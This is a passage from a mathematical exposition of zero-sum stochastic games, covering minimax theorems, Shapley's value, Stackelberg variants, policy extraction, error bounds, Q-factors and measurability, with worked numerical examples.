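We can check the middle row by adding up the payments. The picks match with probability 1/2, so the expected payment in the first round is 1/2. Each later round is a quarter as likely to be played as the one before, so the expected total is ½(1 + ¼ + 1/16 + …) = 2/3.

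### The minimax theorems

Von Neumann proved in 1928 that mixing closes the gap in every matrix game. Let a_ij be the cost when the minimizer picks row i and the maximizer picks column j. There are a mixed action u* for the minimizer, a mixed action v* for the maximizer and a unique number w such that

Σ_i u*_i a_ij ≤ w for every column j, and Σ_j a_ij v*_j ≥ w for every row i.

The minimizer can therefore keep the expected cost at or below w and the maximizer can keep it at or above w, without either seeing the other's choice. The pair (u*, v*) is a saddle point.

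Raghavan, in *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, describes a game with three cards, numbered 1 to 3. The maximizer picks a card and the minimizer tries to guess it, paying 1 per guess and hearing "high" or "low" after each wrong one. A minimizer who knew the card would pay 1. If the maximizer knew the minimizer's plan, the minimizer's best plan would be to guess 2 first, and the minimizer would pay 2. When both players can randomize, the value is 9/5. The maximizer picks cards 1 and 3 with probability 2/5 each and card 2 with probability 1/5. The minimizer guesses 2 first with probability 3/5, and otherwise guesses 1 or 3 first with equal probability, then tries the other of those two if wrong.

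Raghavan's proof of the theorem, based on one by Nash, starts from any pair of mixed actions and adjusts it. Each row whose cost is below the current average gets extra probability in proportion to the difference, and the minimizer's probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. The maximizer's probabilities are adjusted in the same way, except that the columns with above-average cost get the extra probability. This adjustment is a continuous map on pairs of mixed actions, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some pair unchanged. At that pair, at least one row with positive probability costs no less than the average, so it gets no extra probability. If any other row did, scaling would shrink this row's probability, which can't happen because the pair is unchanged. So no row costs less than the average and, by the same argument, no column costs more, which means the pair is a saddle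 point.

Sion's theorem, from 1958, covers many games with infinitely many actions, and the actions need not be probability distributions. It states that

inf over u of sup over v of f(u,v) = sup over v of inf over u of f(u,v)

under these conditions:

- The action sets U and V are convex, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members, and at least one of them is compact. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, compact means closed and bounded.
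- For each v, f is quasi-convex in u: the actions u that cost less than c form a convex set, whatever c is. It is also lower semicontinuous in u, so moving slightly away from some u may raise the cost abruptly but can't lower it abruptly.
- For each u, f is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in v, which are the same two conditions for −f.

Von Neumann's theorem is a special case because the mixed actions over finitely many rows form a convex and compact set, and the expected cost is linear in each player's probabilities.

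Without these conditions, the order of moves can change the cost, as a simple game shows. The minimizer chooses u and the maximizer chooses v, both between 0 and 1, and the cost is (u−v)². If the minimizer moves second, it can match v, and the cost is 0. If the maximizer moves second, the minimizer's best choice is 1/2, and the cost is 1/4. The cost is not quasi-concave in v, since against u = 1/2 the maximizer does better at 0 or 1 than at 1/2. Mixed actions remove this difference, because a maximizer who secretly picks 0 or 1 with equal probability guarantees an expected cost of at least 1/4. However, some one-round games with infinite action sets have no value even in mixed actions.

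### From one round to the whole game

Shapley's theorem extends the saddle point of a matrix game to a Markov game of unlimited length. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, point out that the classical minimax theorem does not apply directly to policies for the whole game, because the total cost is not convex in one player's policy and concave in the other's.

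Sion's weaker conditions can fail too. Suppose there is no discounting and that in state A the maximizer can collect 1 and stop, or move to state B. In state B it can collect 1 or 0. The policy "stop in A, collect 0 in B" yields 1, and so does "move on, collect 1 in B". The policy halfway between them mixes evenly in each state, but it yields only ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 3/4. The total reward is therefore not quasi-concave in the maximizer's action probabilities.

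Shapley instead applied the theorem to one state at a time. Fix a function J and a state x. If the players pick row i and column j, the stage cost plus the expected discounted cost of the next state is

a_ij(x) + α Σ_y q_xy(i,j) J(y),

where q_xy(i,j) is the probability of moving from x to y. These numbers form a table, and its entries do not depend on the probabilities with which the players mix. H(x,u,v,J) is simply the average of the entries when the players draw i from u and j from v. By von Neumann's theorem, the order of the minimum and the maximum does not matter in any state. This holds for every J, so T and T⁻ are the same operator and J⁻ = J*.

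At J*, each state's table has a saddle point. Let μ*(x) and ν*(x) be the two mixed actions. Then, for every u and v,

H(x, μ*(x), v, J*) ≤ J*(x) ≤ H(x, u, ν*(x), J*).

The left inequality bounds what the minimizer pays in one round plus the future, against any v. Adding it up over all rounds, as in the previous section, shows that μ* keeps the total at or below J*(x) against every policy of the maximizer. The right inequality gives the maximizer the matching guarantee. For all policies μ and ν, including history-dependent ones,

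J_{μ*,ν}(x) ≤ J*(x) ≤ J_{μ,ν*}(x).

Neither player can gain by deviating alone, so μ* and ν* are equilibrium policies for the whole game. In the previous section, the maximizer needed a reply to each u to achieve its guarantee. Here, the single mixed action ν*(x) achieves the guarantee against every u, so the maximizer doesn't need to see u before acting.

The game played at each stage depends on the value J of the whole game. Suppose we change the matching game so that it continues with probability 1/2 after a match on 1 and ends after any other outcome. A match on either number still costs 1 immediately. The table now has 1 + J/2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its value is (1 + J/2)/(2 + J/2). Setting this equal to J gives J² + 3J − 2 = 0, so J* is about 0.562. Both players pick 1 with probability about 0.438. In the last round of a finite version they would pick it with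 probability 1/2, because a match on 1 could not lead to further costs.

*Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) defines a maxmin value, which a player can guarantee whatever the others do, and an analogous minmax value. In two-player zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions, the two are equal from every starting state when the players can use mixed strategies, and the paper calls this common amount the value of the game.

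The argument also works without mixing if H meets Sion's conditions in every state and both players have optimal actions there. Goktas and colleagues say that Shapley's results extend directly to stage costs that are convex in the minimizer's action and concave in the maximizer's. But this condition on the stage cost is not enough, because H also depends on the transition probabilities. If the current state costs 0 for every pair of actions, and the game moves with probability (u−v)² to a state that costs 1 and otherwise ends, then H is α(u−v)², which has upper value α/4 and lower value 0. Bertsekas puts the condition on H, which includes the expected future cost.

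### Games in which the players take turns

In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, so no state has both a minimum and a maximum whose order could be swapped. The Bellman operator takes a minimum over actions in the minimizer's states and a maximum over actions in the maximizer's states. *A Common Exponential Lower Bound for Dantzig and Modified Simplex* (2026) uses this form for games without chance moves, where the operator's unique fixed point is the game's value.

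Randomizing does not help in a turn-based game with finitely many actions. The expected cost of a mixed action is an average of the costs of single actions, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) states that Shapley's optimal stationary policies can be chosen to be deterministic in games with perfect information.

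Players need not alternate turns. In *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, Anderson, Darken and Hespanha allow the same player to move several times in a row. One motivating example is network security, where an attacker may act when a computer is vulnerable and a defender may act when a patch is available. Treating a series of moves by one player as a single action would make the turns alternate, but the number of actions would grow quickly. Three successive moves with ten options each would become one choice among 1,000 combined actions, instead of three choices among ten.

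Anderson and colleagues write the equation from the standpoint of the player about to move. Let W(x) be the total that the player to move in x can expect to gain. That player maximizes the immediate gain plus W at the next state if the same player moves again, or minus W if the turn passes to the opponent. The same maximization therefore applies to both players, and it yields a pure saddle point. They prove this by adding up one-round inequalities, much as before. Since the game has no discounting, they instead assume that the absolute values of the expected values of W along the play have a finite sum under every pair of policies.

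Bertsekas uses the same idea to separate the two players' choices in a game where the maximizer sees u. The minimizer acts in state x. The pair (x,u) then becomes the maximizer's state, since it contains everything that the maximizer needs to know. The single equation for J* turns into two:

J₁*(x) = inf over u of J₂*(x,u),

J₂*(x,u) = sup over v of [ g(x,u,v) + α Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) J₁*(y) ].

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the original equation, so J₁* = J*. In the matching game with a maximizer who copies, J₂* is 2 after either pick, and J₁* is also 2.

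As written, the first equation involves no discounting. A change of size d in J₂ can produce a change of size d in J₁, so the operator that updates both functions at once is not a contraction in the ordinary sup-norm. Bertsekas therefore spreads the discounting over both steps with a number β that is greater than 1 but small enough that αβ is less than 1:

J₁*(x) = (1/β) inf over u of J₂*(x,u),

J₂*(x,u) = sup over v of [ g(x,u,v) + αβ Σ_y p(y | x,u,v) J₁*(y) ].

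The first step now shrinks distances by a factor of 1/β and the second by a factor of αβ. With α = 0.9 and β = 1.054, both factors are about 0.949. The solution of the original equation is J* = βJ₁*. Bertsekas introduced the pair of equations as the basis for a policy-iteration algorithm.

Bertsekas calls J₁* the min-max value and J₂* the max-min value, because the maximizer moves first if play starts at (x,u). J₂* differs from the lower value J⁻ because the minimizer has already committed to u and the maximizer still moves after the minimizer in every later round. In the matching game, J₂* is 2 and J⁻ is 0.

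### Seeing the policy and seeing the action

Bertsekas also applies the device to Markov games with simultaneous choices. There, the maximizer's state is (x,u), where u is the minimizer's mixed action, so the maximizer knows the probabilities of the minimizer's actions but not which action is drawn.

In the matching game, that distinction changes the maximizer's payoff by 4/3. If the minimizer always picks each number with probability 1/2, a maximizer who knows only these probabilities can't do better than 2/3, because every pick matches with probability 1/2. A maximizer who sees the number drawn can copy it every time and receives 2, so randomizing no longer protects the minimizer.

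What the order of the infimum and the supremum means in the Bellman equation therefore depends on what u represents. If u is an action, "inf sup" describes a maximizer who sees the action. If u is a mixed action, it describes a maximizer who knows the policy, and von Neumann's theorem shows that this knowledge gives the maximizer no advantage against a minimizer who plays optimally.

It is worth something against a minimizer who doesn't. With J* = 2/3, a match costs 1 + ½ · 2/3 = 4/3, including the future. If the minimizer picks 1 with probability p in this round and plays optimally afterward, the maximizer's best reply yields

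J₂*(p) = (4/3) · max(p, 1−p).

This is 2/3 at p = 1/2, 0.8 at p = 0.6 and 4/3 if the minimizer picks 1 for certain. It rises from 0.8 to about 0.857 if the minimizer picks 1 with probability 0.6 in every round rather than just once.

In any finite Markov game, J₂*(x,u) is likewise the largest of m linear functions of u, one for each of the maximizer's m columns. The maximizer doesn't need to mix in reply to a known u, because some column always achieves the maximum. It needs to mix only if the minimizer could otherwise anticipate its choice.

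### When mixing splits a population

Shapley's argument depends on H being an average of table entries, but *Stochastic Games with Distributional Entropy Objectives* describes games in which it isn't. The state of such a game is a probability distribution over finitely many locations, for example the share of a system's jobs on each server. The cost of a round is the Shannon entropy of the distribution, which is 0 if everything is in one place and 1 if it is spread evenly over two. The minimizer tries to concentrate the jobs, and the maximizer tries to disperse them.

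In one version of the game, a mixed action splits the mass at a location in proportion to the action's probabilities. For example, if a player sends jobs to one server with probability 0.3 and to another with probability 0.7, 30% of the jobs at that location go to the first and 70% to the second. The min-max and max-min operators are still contractions, but their fixed points can differ.

The paper's counterexample has four locations and no chance moves. Half of the mass starts at a location that the minimizer controls and half at one that the maximizer controls. Each player splits the mass between two final locations, where it stays forever. If the minimizer sends a share x to the second final location and the maximizer sends a share y, that location ends up with (x+y)/2 of the total. With costs scaled by 1−α, the discounted total is

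(1−α) + α h((x+y)/2),

where h(z) is the entropy of a split into z and 1−z. The first term comes from the even starting distribution, which has entropy 1.

If the maximizer moves second, it can choose y = 1−x, which makes the final split even and the total 1 whatever the minimizer did. If the minimizer moves second, its best reply is to send everything to whichever final location will already receive more. The maximizer's best choice is then y = 1/2, which leads to a split of 1/4 and 3/4. The lower value is (1−α) + αh(1/4), where h(1/4) is about 0.811. With α = 0.9, the lower value is about 0.83 and the upper value is 1.

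Sion's theorem doesn't apply because the cost is not quasi-convex in x. Against y = 1/2, both x = 0 and x = 1 lead to an entropy of 0.811, but splitting the mass with x = 1/2 leads to an entropy of 1, the worst result for the minimizer. Having only one player control each location, as in a turn-based game, doesn't solve the problem, because the state is the whole distribution and both players act at once when mass lies at both players' locations.

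In this example, the minimizer can close the gap by tossing a secret coin before the game. If the minimizer chooses x = 0 or x = 1 with equal probability and moves all of its mass accordingly, the average entropy is at most h(1/4) for every y, so it can guarantee the lower value without seeing y. This kind of randomness differs from dividing the mass between plans, because the coin selects one plan for all of it.

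The paper uses this second kind of randomness in two other versions of the game. Each player draws a complete plan, with one action for every location under that player's control, and the two plans determine the movement. In one version the transition probabilities still split the mass, and in the other each location's outcome is also drawn at random. Each pair of plans gives a single number for the future cost. These numbers form a finite table, so von Neumann's theorem applies again, and both versions have a value and optimal stationary policies. Each value is at most the lower value of the version in which mixing splits the mass, because the entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies.

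### When the first move limits the second

In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. The leader's action may restrict what the follower can do. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald study zero-sum games of this kind that last many rounds. One application is a market in which the minimizer sets prices and the maximizer allocates goods and savings to the buyers. Prices determine what the buyers can afford, so the minimizer's choice affects which allocations are possible. Bertsekas likewise lets the controller's action in a control problem affect which disturbances are possible.

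We write V(x,u) for the actions open to the maximizer after u. The Bellman operator becomes

(TJ)(x) = inf over u in U(x) of sup over v in V(x,u) of H(x,u,v,J).

The contraction proof is unchanged because it compares the costs of J and J′ at the same u, where the maximizer has the same options. Goktas and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, without requiring the costs to be convex or concave. They also prove that its fixed point is the cost under stationary policies in which the leader plays optimally from every state and the follower gives a best response.

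With such a restriction, moving second can be a disadvantage. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas and Greenwald, 2021) gives a one-round example. The minimizer chooses u and the maximizer chooses v, both between −1 and 1, subject to u + v ≤ 0. The objective is u² + v + 1. If the minimizer leads, the maximizer answers with v = −u, the largest number allowed. The objective is then u² − u + 1, so the minimizer chooses u = 1/2, which gives 3/4. If the maximizer leads, it chooses v = 1, which leaves u = −1 as the minimizer's only choice and gives 3.

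The max-min value, 3, is therefore larger than the min-max value, 3/4, which is impossible in an ordinary game. The proof that the lower value never exceeds the upper value doesn't apply here because it compared both sides with f(u′,v′) for arbitrary u′ and v′, and some pairs are now not allowed. The cost is convex in u and linear in v, and the constraint is linear, so the restriction on pairs alone causes the reversal.

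The leader may also have no optimal policy. Goktas and colleagues assume that the stage cost and the constraint function are continuous, the costs are bounded, the action sets are compact and the follower always has at least one permitted action. These assumptions are not quite enough to guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Suppose the leader chooses u and the follower chooses v, both between 0 and 1, subject to uv ≤ 0, and the cost is u + v. If u is positive, the follower must choose v = 0 and the cost is u. If u = 0, the follower can choose v = 1, which makes the cost 1. The leader can therefore bring the cost as close to 0 as desired but can't make it equal 0.

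The missing condition is that the follower's set of options must vary continuously with the leader's action. In the example, this set jumps from the single number 0 to the whole interval when u reaches 0. Goktas and Greenwald had already noted in 2021 that a continuous constraint function does not guarantee this condition. *Convex-Concave Zero-Sum Markov Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Prakash and Greenwald, 2024) includes it when restating the existence result. The transition probabilities must also vary continuously with the actions, since a jump in the expected future cost can have the same effect.

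If the example repeats forever with discount factor α, the Bellman equation is J = αJ, and its solution is J = 0. A leader who chooses the same small u in every round has a total discounted loss of u/(1−α), so an ε-optimal policy exists for every ε > 0, but no policy achieves a loss of 0.

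## Reading policies off the solution

Once we know J*, finding a policy for the whole game comes down to solving a one-round problem in each state. Bertsekas gives a recipe with two steps. For every state x, first find an action for the minimizer that attains the infimum in the Bellman equation:

μ*(x) minimizes sup over v of H(x,u,v,J*).

Then find the maximizer's most damaging reply to that action:

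ν*(x) maximizes H(x,μ*(x),v,J*).

A minimizer policy is greedy for a function J if, in every state, it solves the first problem with J in place of J*. So μ* is greedy for J*.

We have already seen, by adding up the costs of all rounds, that such a policy guarantees J*. There is a shorter argument based on T̄_μ, the operator that fixes the minimizer's policy μ and lets the maximizer respond. Since μ* attains the infimum in every state,

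T̄_{μ*}J* = TJ* = J*.

So J* is a fixed point of T̄_{μ*}. Since T̄_{μ*} is a contraction, its only fixed point is J_{μ*}, the cost of μ* against a worst-case response. Therefore J_{μ*} = J* in every state, which means μ* is optimal wherever the game starts.

Conversely, if a stationary policy μ has cost J_μ = J*, then T̄_μJ* = J* = TJ*, so μ attains the infimum in every state. Therefore, a stationary policy is optimal from every state if and only if it is greedy for J*.

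Szepesvari (1998) shows that, under monotonicity and continuity conditions, policies greedy for the optimal cost are optimal in a large class of sequential decision problems. Some such condition is necessary, because in some undiscounted games a greedy policy is worthless.

### Worst-case responses and equilibrium policies

The policy ν* from the second step is a worst-case response to μ*. Since T_{μ*,ν*}J* = J*, it secures J* for the maximizer, but only if the minimizer plays μ*. An equilibrium policy for the maximizer has to secure J* against every minimizer policy.

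The matching game shows how different the two can be. If both players pick in secret, J* = 2/3, and the optimal μ* picks each number with probability 1/2. Every maximizer policy then matches with probability 1/2 and receives 2/3, so every maximizer policy, including "always pick 1", is a worst-case response to μ*. But a minimizer who expects "always pick 1" picks 2, pays nothing and ends the game.

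Between these extremes, suppose the maximizer picks 1 with probability q in every round, and let m be the smaller of q and 1−q. The minimizer's best reply is to pick the number the maximizer picks less often, which gives J = m(1 + J/2), so J = m/(1 − m/2). This is 0 at q = 1, 0.5 at q = 0.4, and reaches the game's value of 2/3 only at q = 1/2.

In terms of H, a worst-case response ν satisfies H(x,μ*(x),ν(x),J*) = J*(x), which concerns a single minimizer action in each state. An equilibrium policy must also satisfy

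J*(x) ≤ H(x,u,ν(x),J*) for every u.

Every equilibrium policy is a worst-case response to μ*, because this inequality at u = μ*(x) and the minimizer's guarantee together imply that H equals J*(x). A worst-case response to μ* need not be an equilibrium policy, as "always pick 1" shows.

Bertsekas remarks that if the order of minimization and maximization doesn't matter, one can show that (μ*,ν*) is a saddle point. This holds for a suitable choice of ν*, but the second step of the recipe doesn't guarantee such a choice. That step does guarantee it if, in each state, a saddle point exists and only one action maximizes H(x,μ*(x),v,J*), since the equilibrium action must then be that maximizer.

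A maximizer who sees u before choosing faces a similar problem. In that version of the matching game, μ* may be "always pick 1", and the recipe then gives ν* = "always pick 1". If the minimizer deviates to 2, the maximizer receives nothing under this fixed policy but would have received 2 by copying u. The maximizer needs a reply to every u, which it can find by maximizing H(x,u,v,J*) over v for each u separately.

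When the upper and lower values differ, no pair of policies is an equilibrium. A maximizer who has to move first can't use J* and must instead solve the other Bellman equation, with the supremum outside, and read a policy off J⁻. Bertsekas and Li (2025), in *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat a zero-sum game as two separate control problems. They think the two values are unlikely to agree in practical adversarial problems, with the important exceptions of discounted Markov games with mixed actions and games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

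The distinction matters less in control against an unknown disturbance. The engineer chooses only the minimizer's policy, and a worst-case response to that policy is enough to show which disturbances would degrade its performance most.

### Linear programming gives both policies

In a Markov game with finitely many actions, both equilibrium policies come from the matrix game in each state. Take a game with one live state and no discounting, in which the players choose in secret. The stage costs are 3 and 1 in the first row and 0 and 3 in the second. If the players choose row 1 and column 1, the game continues with probability 1/2. After any other outcome it ends. The solution of the Bellman equation is J* = 2, so the entry for row 1 and column 1 is 3 + ½ · 2 = 4, and the table with future costs included is:

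| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 3 |

Write c_ij for the entries. The minimizer wants probabilities u_i that make the larger of the two column averages as small as possible. A maximum is not a linear function, but von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, uses a standard way around this: the largest of several numbers is the smallest w that none of them exceeds. The minimizer's problem then becomes a linear program, the minimization of a linear function under linear constraints:

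minimize w subject to Σ_i u_i c_ij ≤ w for every column j, with u_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i u_i = 1.

In the example, the constraints are 4u₁ ≤ w and u₁ + 3u₂ ≤ w. With u₂ = 1 − u₁, the second average is 3 − 2u₁. As u₁ rises, the first average rises and the second falls. They are equal at u₁ = 1/2, where both are 2, so μ* = (1/2, 1/2).

The maximizer wants to make the smallest row average as large as possible:

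maximize z subject to Σ_j c_ij v_j ≥ z for every row i, with v_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j v_j = 1.

Here the row averages are 4v₁ + v₂ and 3v₂. They are equal at v₁ = 1/3, where both are 2, so ν* = (1/3, 2/3).

No feasible z can exceed a feasible w, since the average cost under u and v is at least z and at most w. The two programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the strong duality theorem of linear programming. Von Stengel derives von Neumann's minimax theorem this way. Solvers usually return both the primal and dual solutions, so solving one linear program per state gives both players' mixed actions.

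In the dual solution, the maximizer's probability for a column is the rate at which the value rises when every cost in that column increases by the same amount. For example, adding 0.3 to both entries of column 1 lowers the minimizer's best u₁ to 0.45 and raises the value from 2 to 2.1, an increase of 0.3 × 1/3.

A second form of the program has no separate variable for the value. We add a constant to all entries to make them positive, which shifts the value by that constant and leaves the optimal mixed actions unchanged. We can then set p_i = u_i/w and maximize Σ_i p_i, subject to Σ_i p_i c_ij ≤ 1 for every column. The value of the shifted table is 1 divided by the maximum sum.

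In this game too, every maximizer policy is a worst-case response to μ*, because both columns cost 2 on average against it. But if the maximizer always picks column 1, the minimizer can switch to row 2 and reduce the cost to 0, and if the maximizer always picks column 2, the minimizer can switch to row 1 and reduce the cost to 1. Copying the minimizer's probabilities, (1/2, 1/2), doesn't guarantee an average cost of 2 either, because row 2 costs only 1.5 on average against them.

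A linear program may have several optimal solutions. Any optimal u forms a saddle point with any optimal v, because u keeps the cost at or below the value whatever the maximizer does, and v keeps it at or above the value whatever the minimizer does. The players therefore don't have to coordinate on which solution to use.

### When no action attains the infimum

The minimizer always has a best mixed action when there are finitely many rows and columns, but may not with other action sets. For example, if the minimizer chooses any u in (0,1] each round and pays u, then J* is 0 but every action means paying more than 0, so the first step of the recipe has no solution.

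Letting the policy depend on past play doesn't help, because after the first round the minimizer still can't guarantee less than J* from the next state. A policy that guaranteed exactly J*(x) would therefore have to begin with an action that attains the infimum at x, and no such action exists.

The minimizer can still pick an action within ε of the infimum in each state. As in the proof that J* is the game's value, the errors add up to at most ε + αε + α²ε + …, so

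J_μ ≤ J* + ε/(1−α).

In the example, a minimizer who loses ε every round has a total discounted loss of exactly ε/(1−α), so the bound can't be improved. With α = 0.99, a policy may need actions within 0.001 of the infimum to be within 0.1 of the value.

The factor 1/(1−α) comes from repeating the same error in every round. A minimizer who keeps track of the round number can avoid this factor by making smaller errors in later rounds. If the errors are ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − α/2), which is less than 2ε for every discount factor. The resulting policy is no longer stationary.

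The maximizer may also lack a best action, and the same calculation bounds the loss from an approximate choice. With a continuum of states, the selected actions must also form a measurable function of the state, or the expected costs may not be defined.

### Policies from an approximate solution

In practice we often have only an approximation J, with ‖J − J*‖ ≤ ε. Let μ be greedy for J, so that T̄_μJ = TJ. Since J_μ = T̄_μJ_μ and J* = TJ*, we can go from J_μ to J* by way of TJ:

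‖J_μ − J*‖ ≤ ‖T̄_μJ_μ − T̄_μJ‖ + ‖TJ − TJ*‖ ≤ α‖J_μ − J‖ + αε.

The distance from J_μ to J is at most ‖J_μ − J*‖ + ε, so

‖J_μ − J*‖ ≤ α‖J_μ − J*‖ + 2αε,

and solving for the distance gives

‖J_μ − J*‖ ≤ 2αε/(1−α).

With ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 1.8 for α = 0.9 and 19.8 for α = 0.99. If the minimizer also solves each one-round problem only to within δ, the bound becomes (2αε + δ)/(1−α). *Value function approximation in zero–sum Markov games* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2002) extended error bounds from problems with one decision maker to Markov games.

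The loss can be this large even without an active opponent. Let α = 0.9. In state A, the minimizer can stay at a cost of 0.18 or move for free to state B, where all costs are zero. Moving is optimal, so J* is 0 in both states. Suppose that the approximation is off by 0.1 in opposite directions, with J(A) = −0.1 and J(B) = 0.1. Staying then appears to cost 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, and moving appears to cost 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. Because the two choices look equal, a greedy minimizer may stay in every round, for a total discounted cost of 0.18/(1−0.9) = 1.8.

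Looking further ahead lowers the bound on the loss. If the minimizer solves a game of ℓ rounds, with J as the cost of what follows, and plays the first action of the solution, its policy is greedy for Tˡ⁻¹J, which is within αˡ⁻¹ε of J*. The loss is therefore at most 2αˡε/(1−α). In the example, two rounds are enough, because TJ is 0.09 in both states and moving then clearly has the lower cost. Bertsekas and Li note that most programs for two-player games, including chess programs, choose their moves by looking ahead in this way. This bound doesn't apply to chess, because chess has no discounting.

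The bound contains ε, which depends on the unknown J*. It also says nothing about the maximizer's policy. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, prove a bound that avoids both problems. It uses the residual r = ‖TJ − J‖, which anyone who has computed J and TJ can measure. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be a saddle point of the matrix game that J defines in each state x. Then, for all policies μ′ and ν′,

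J_{μ,ν′}(x) − 2αr/(1−α) ≤ J_{μ,ν}(x) ≤ J_{μ′,ν}(x) + 2αr/(1−α).

In other words, neither player can gain more than 2αr/(1−α) by deviating alone.

The proof relies on a fact from the section on contraction: after one application of a contraction to J, the remaining distance to its fixed point is at most α/(1−α) times the length of the step. Because the actions are saddle points, three operators agree at J:

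T̄_μJ = T_{μ,ν}J = TJ.

All three steps from J have length r, so the fixed points J_μ and J_{μ,ν} are each within αr/(1−α) of TJ and within 2αr/(1−α) of each other. Since J_μ is the most that the maximizer can obtain against μ, the maximizer can gain at most 2αr/(1−α) by deviating from ν. The same argument with ν fixed gives the same bound on the minimizer's gain from deviating from μ. J* is also within αr/(1−α) of TJ, so the maximizer can obtain at most 2αr/(1−α) more than the value against μ.

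Using ε to derive the bound gives a much weaker result. A residual of r guarantees only that J is within r/(1−α) of J*, and substituting this for ε in the earlier bound gives 2αr/(1−α)². For α = 0.9 and r = 0.01, that is 1.8, compared with 0.18 from the direct argument. Badger and colleagues note that their bound is also tighter than those of Williams and Baird (1993) and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2021).

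The game with costs 3, 1, 0 and 3 shows how the bound compares with the actual loss. It stops with probability at least 1/2 in each round, so 1/2 takes the place of α and the bound is 2r. Starting from J = 0 and applying T repeatedly gives:

| J | TJ | Residual r | Greedy probability of row 1 | Worst-case cost | Loss | Bound 2r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.571 | 0.571 | 3.6 |
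| 1.8 | 1.983 | 0.183 | 0.508 | 2.045 | 0.045 | 0.366 |
| 1.983 | 1.999 | 0.016 | 0.501 | 2.004 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

A minimizer who ignores the chance of having to play again, as in the first row, picks row 1 too often. The bound overstates the loss by a factor of six to eight here, and it can overstate it by more in other games. In the matching game with secret picks, for example, the greedy policy is (1/2, 1/2) for every J > −2, which is optimal however inaccurate J is within that range.

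### Q-factors

To find a policy from J*, the players need to know the stage costs and the transition probabilities, since both enter the table for each state. They can avoid this by storing the tables themselves. The Q-factor of a state x, a row i and a column j is

Q*(x,i,j) = a_ij(x) + α Σ_y q_xy(i,j) J*(y),

the expected cost if the players choose i and j now and play optimally afterward. The entries 4, 1, 0 and 3 in the earlier example are Q-factors.

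Write Q*(x) for the whole table in state x and val for the value of a matrix game. Then J*(x) = val[Q*(x)], and the Bellman equation becomes an equation for the Q-factors alone:

Q*(x,i,j) = a_ij(x) + α Σ_y q_xy(i,j) val[Q*(y)].

In *A Generalized Minimax Q-learning Algorithm for Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Diddigi, Kamanchi and Bhatnagar (2019) read both players' policies off these tables of Q-factors by solving the matrix game in each state. This step doesn't use the transition probabilities, which makes Q-factors useful for players who learn from observed play.

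Picking the action with the lowest Q-factor is enough for a single decision maker, but not for a player in a game with secret choices. The lowest entry in the example is 0, in row 2, but a minimizer who always picks row 2 ends up with 3 if the maximizer picks column 2. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) demonstrates an algorithm of this kind on a simple two-player game whose optimal policy is probabilistic.

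If every entry of Q is within ε of Q*, then the policy that plays the minimizer's optimal mixed action μ(x) for Q(x) in each state x is within 2ε/(1−α) of optimal. Against any column, the expected entry of Q(x) under μ(x) is at most val[Q(x)], so the expected entry of Q*(x) is at most val[Q(x)] + ε. As in Shapley's contraction proof, the values of the two tables differ by at most the largest difference between their entries, so val[Q(x)] is at most J*(x) + ε. The action μ(x) is therefore within 2ε of optimal in every state, and the argument for approximate choices then gives the bound for the policy.

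This also explains the factor α in the bound for an approximate J. An error of ε in J produces an error of at most αε in the Q-factors computed from it, because α multiplies the future cost. Substituting αε for ε gives 2αε/(1−α) again.

The tables need not even converge to Q* for the policies to be right. Diddigi and colleagues work with modified Q-factors,

Q†(x,i,j) = w Q*(x,i,j) + (1−w) J*(x),

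where w is a positive number that they choose to speed up the computation. They show that both tables have the same value in every state. The optimal mixed actions are also the same, since Q† only rescales each table by a positive factor and adds a constant. In the matching game with secret picks, Q* has 4/3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. With w = 1/2, Q† has 1 on the diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere, and its value is still 2/3, with each player picking each number with probability 1/2.

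Q-factors take more space to store than J*. With 1,000 states and ten actions for each player, J* consists of 1,000 numbers and Q* of 100,000. If the maximizer sees the minimizer's action, the minimizer needs to store only the largest Q-factor for each state x and action u, which is 10,000 numbers. These are the values J₂*(x,u) from the two-step form of the Bellman equation, and μ*(x) is the action u that minimizes J₂*(x,u). The maximizer still needs the full table, or at least a record of the best reply to each u in each state.

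## Continuous states and actions

If a price or a position can take any value in a range, the players can't list the states in a table. The Bellman equation keeps its form, with an integral in place of the sum over next states:

H(x,u,v,J) = g(x,u,v) + α ∫ J(y) p(dy | x,u,v).

The contraction proof compares TJ and TJ′ one state at a time, so it doesn't depend on how many states there are. But it assumes the integral exists, which requires J to be measurable. Since we apply T repeatedly, TJ must be measurable too.

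### When TJ is not measurable

To average J over the next state, we need the probability that J exceeds c at that state, for every number c. A probability distribution on the real line assigns a probability to every Borel set, meaning any set we can build from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. J is Borel measurable if, for every c, the states where J exceeds c form a Borel set.

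Taking a supremum can destroy Borel measurability. Let B be a Borel set in the plane, and let f(x,v) be 1 if (x,v) is in B and 0 otherwise. The supremum of f over v is then 1 exactly when x is in the projection of B onto the horizontal axis. This projection is called an analytic set, and it need not be a Borel set.

This is manageable for a single decision maker. Analytic sets are universally measurable, which means every probability distribution still assigns them a probability. We can therefore work with universally measurable functions instead of Borel measurable ones.

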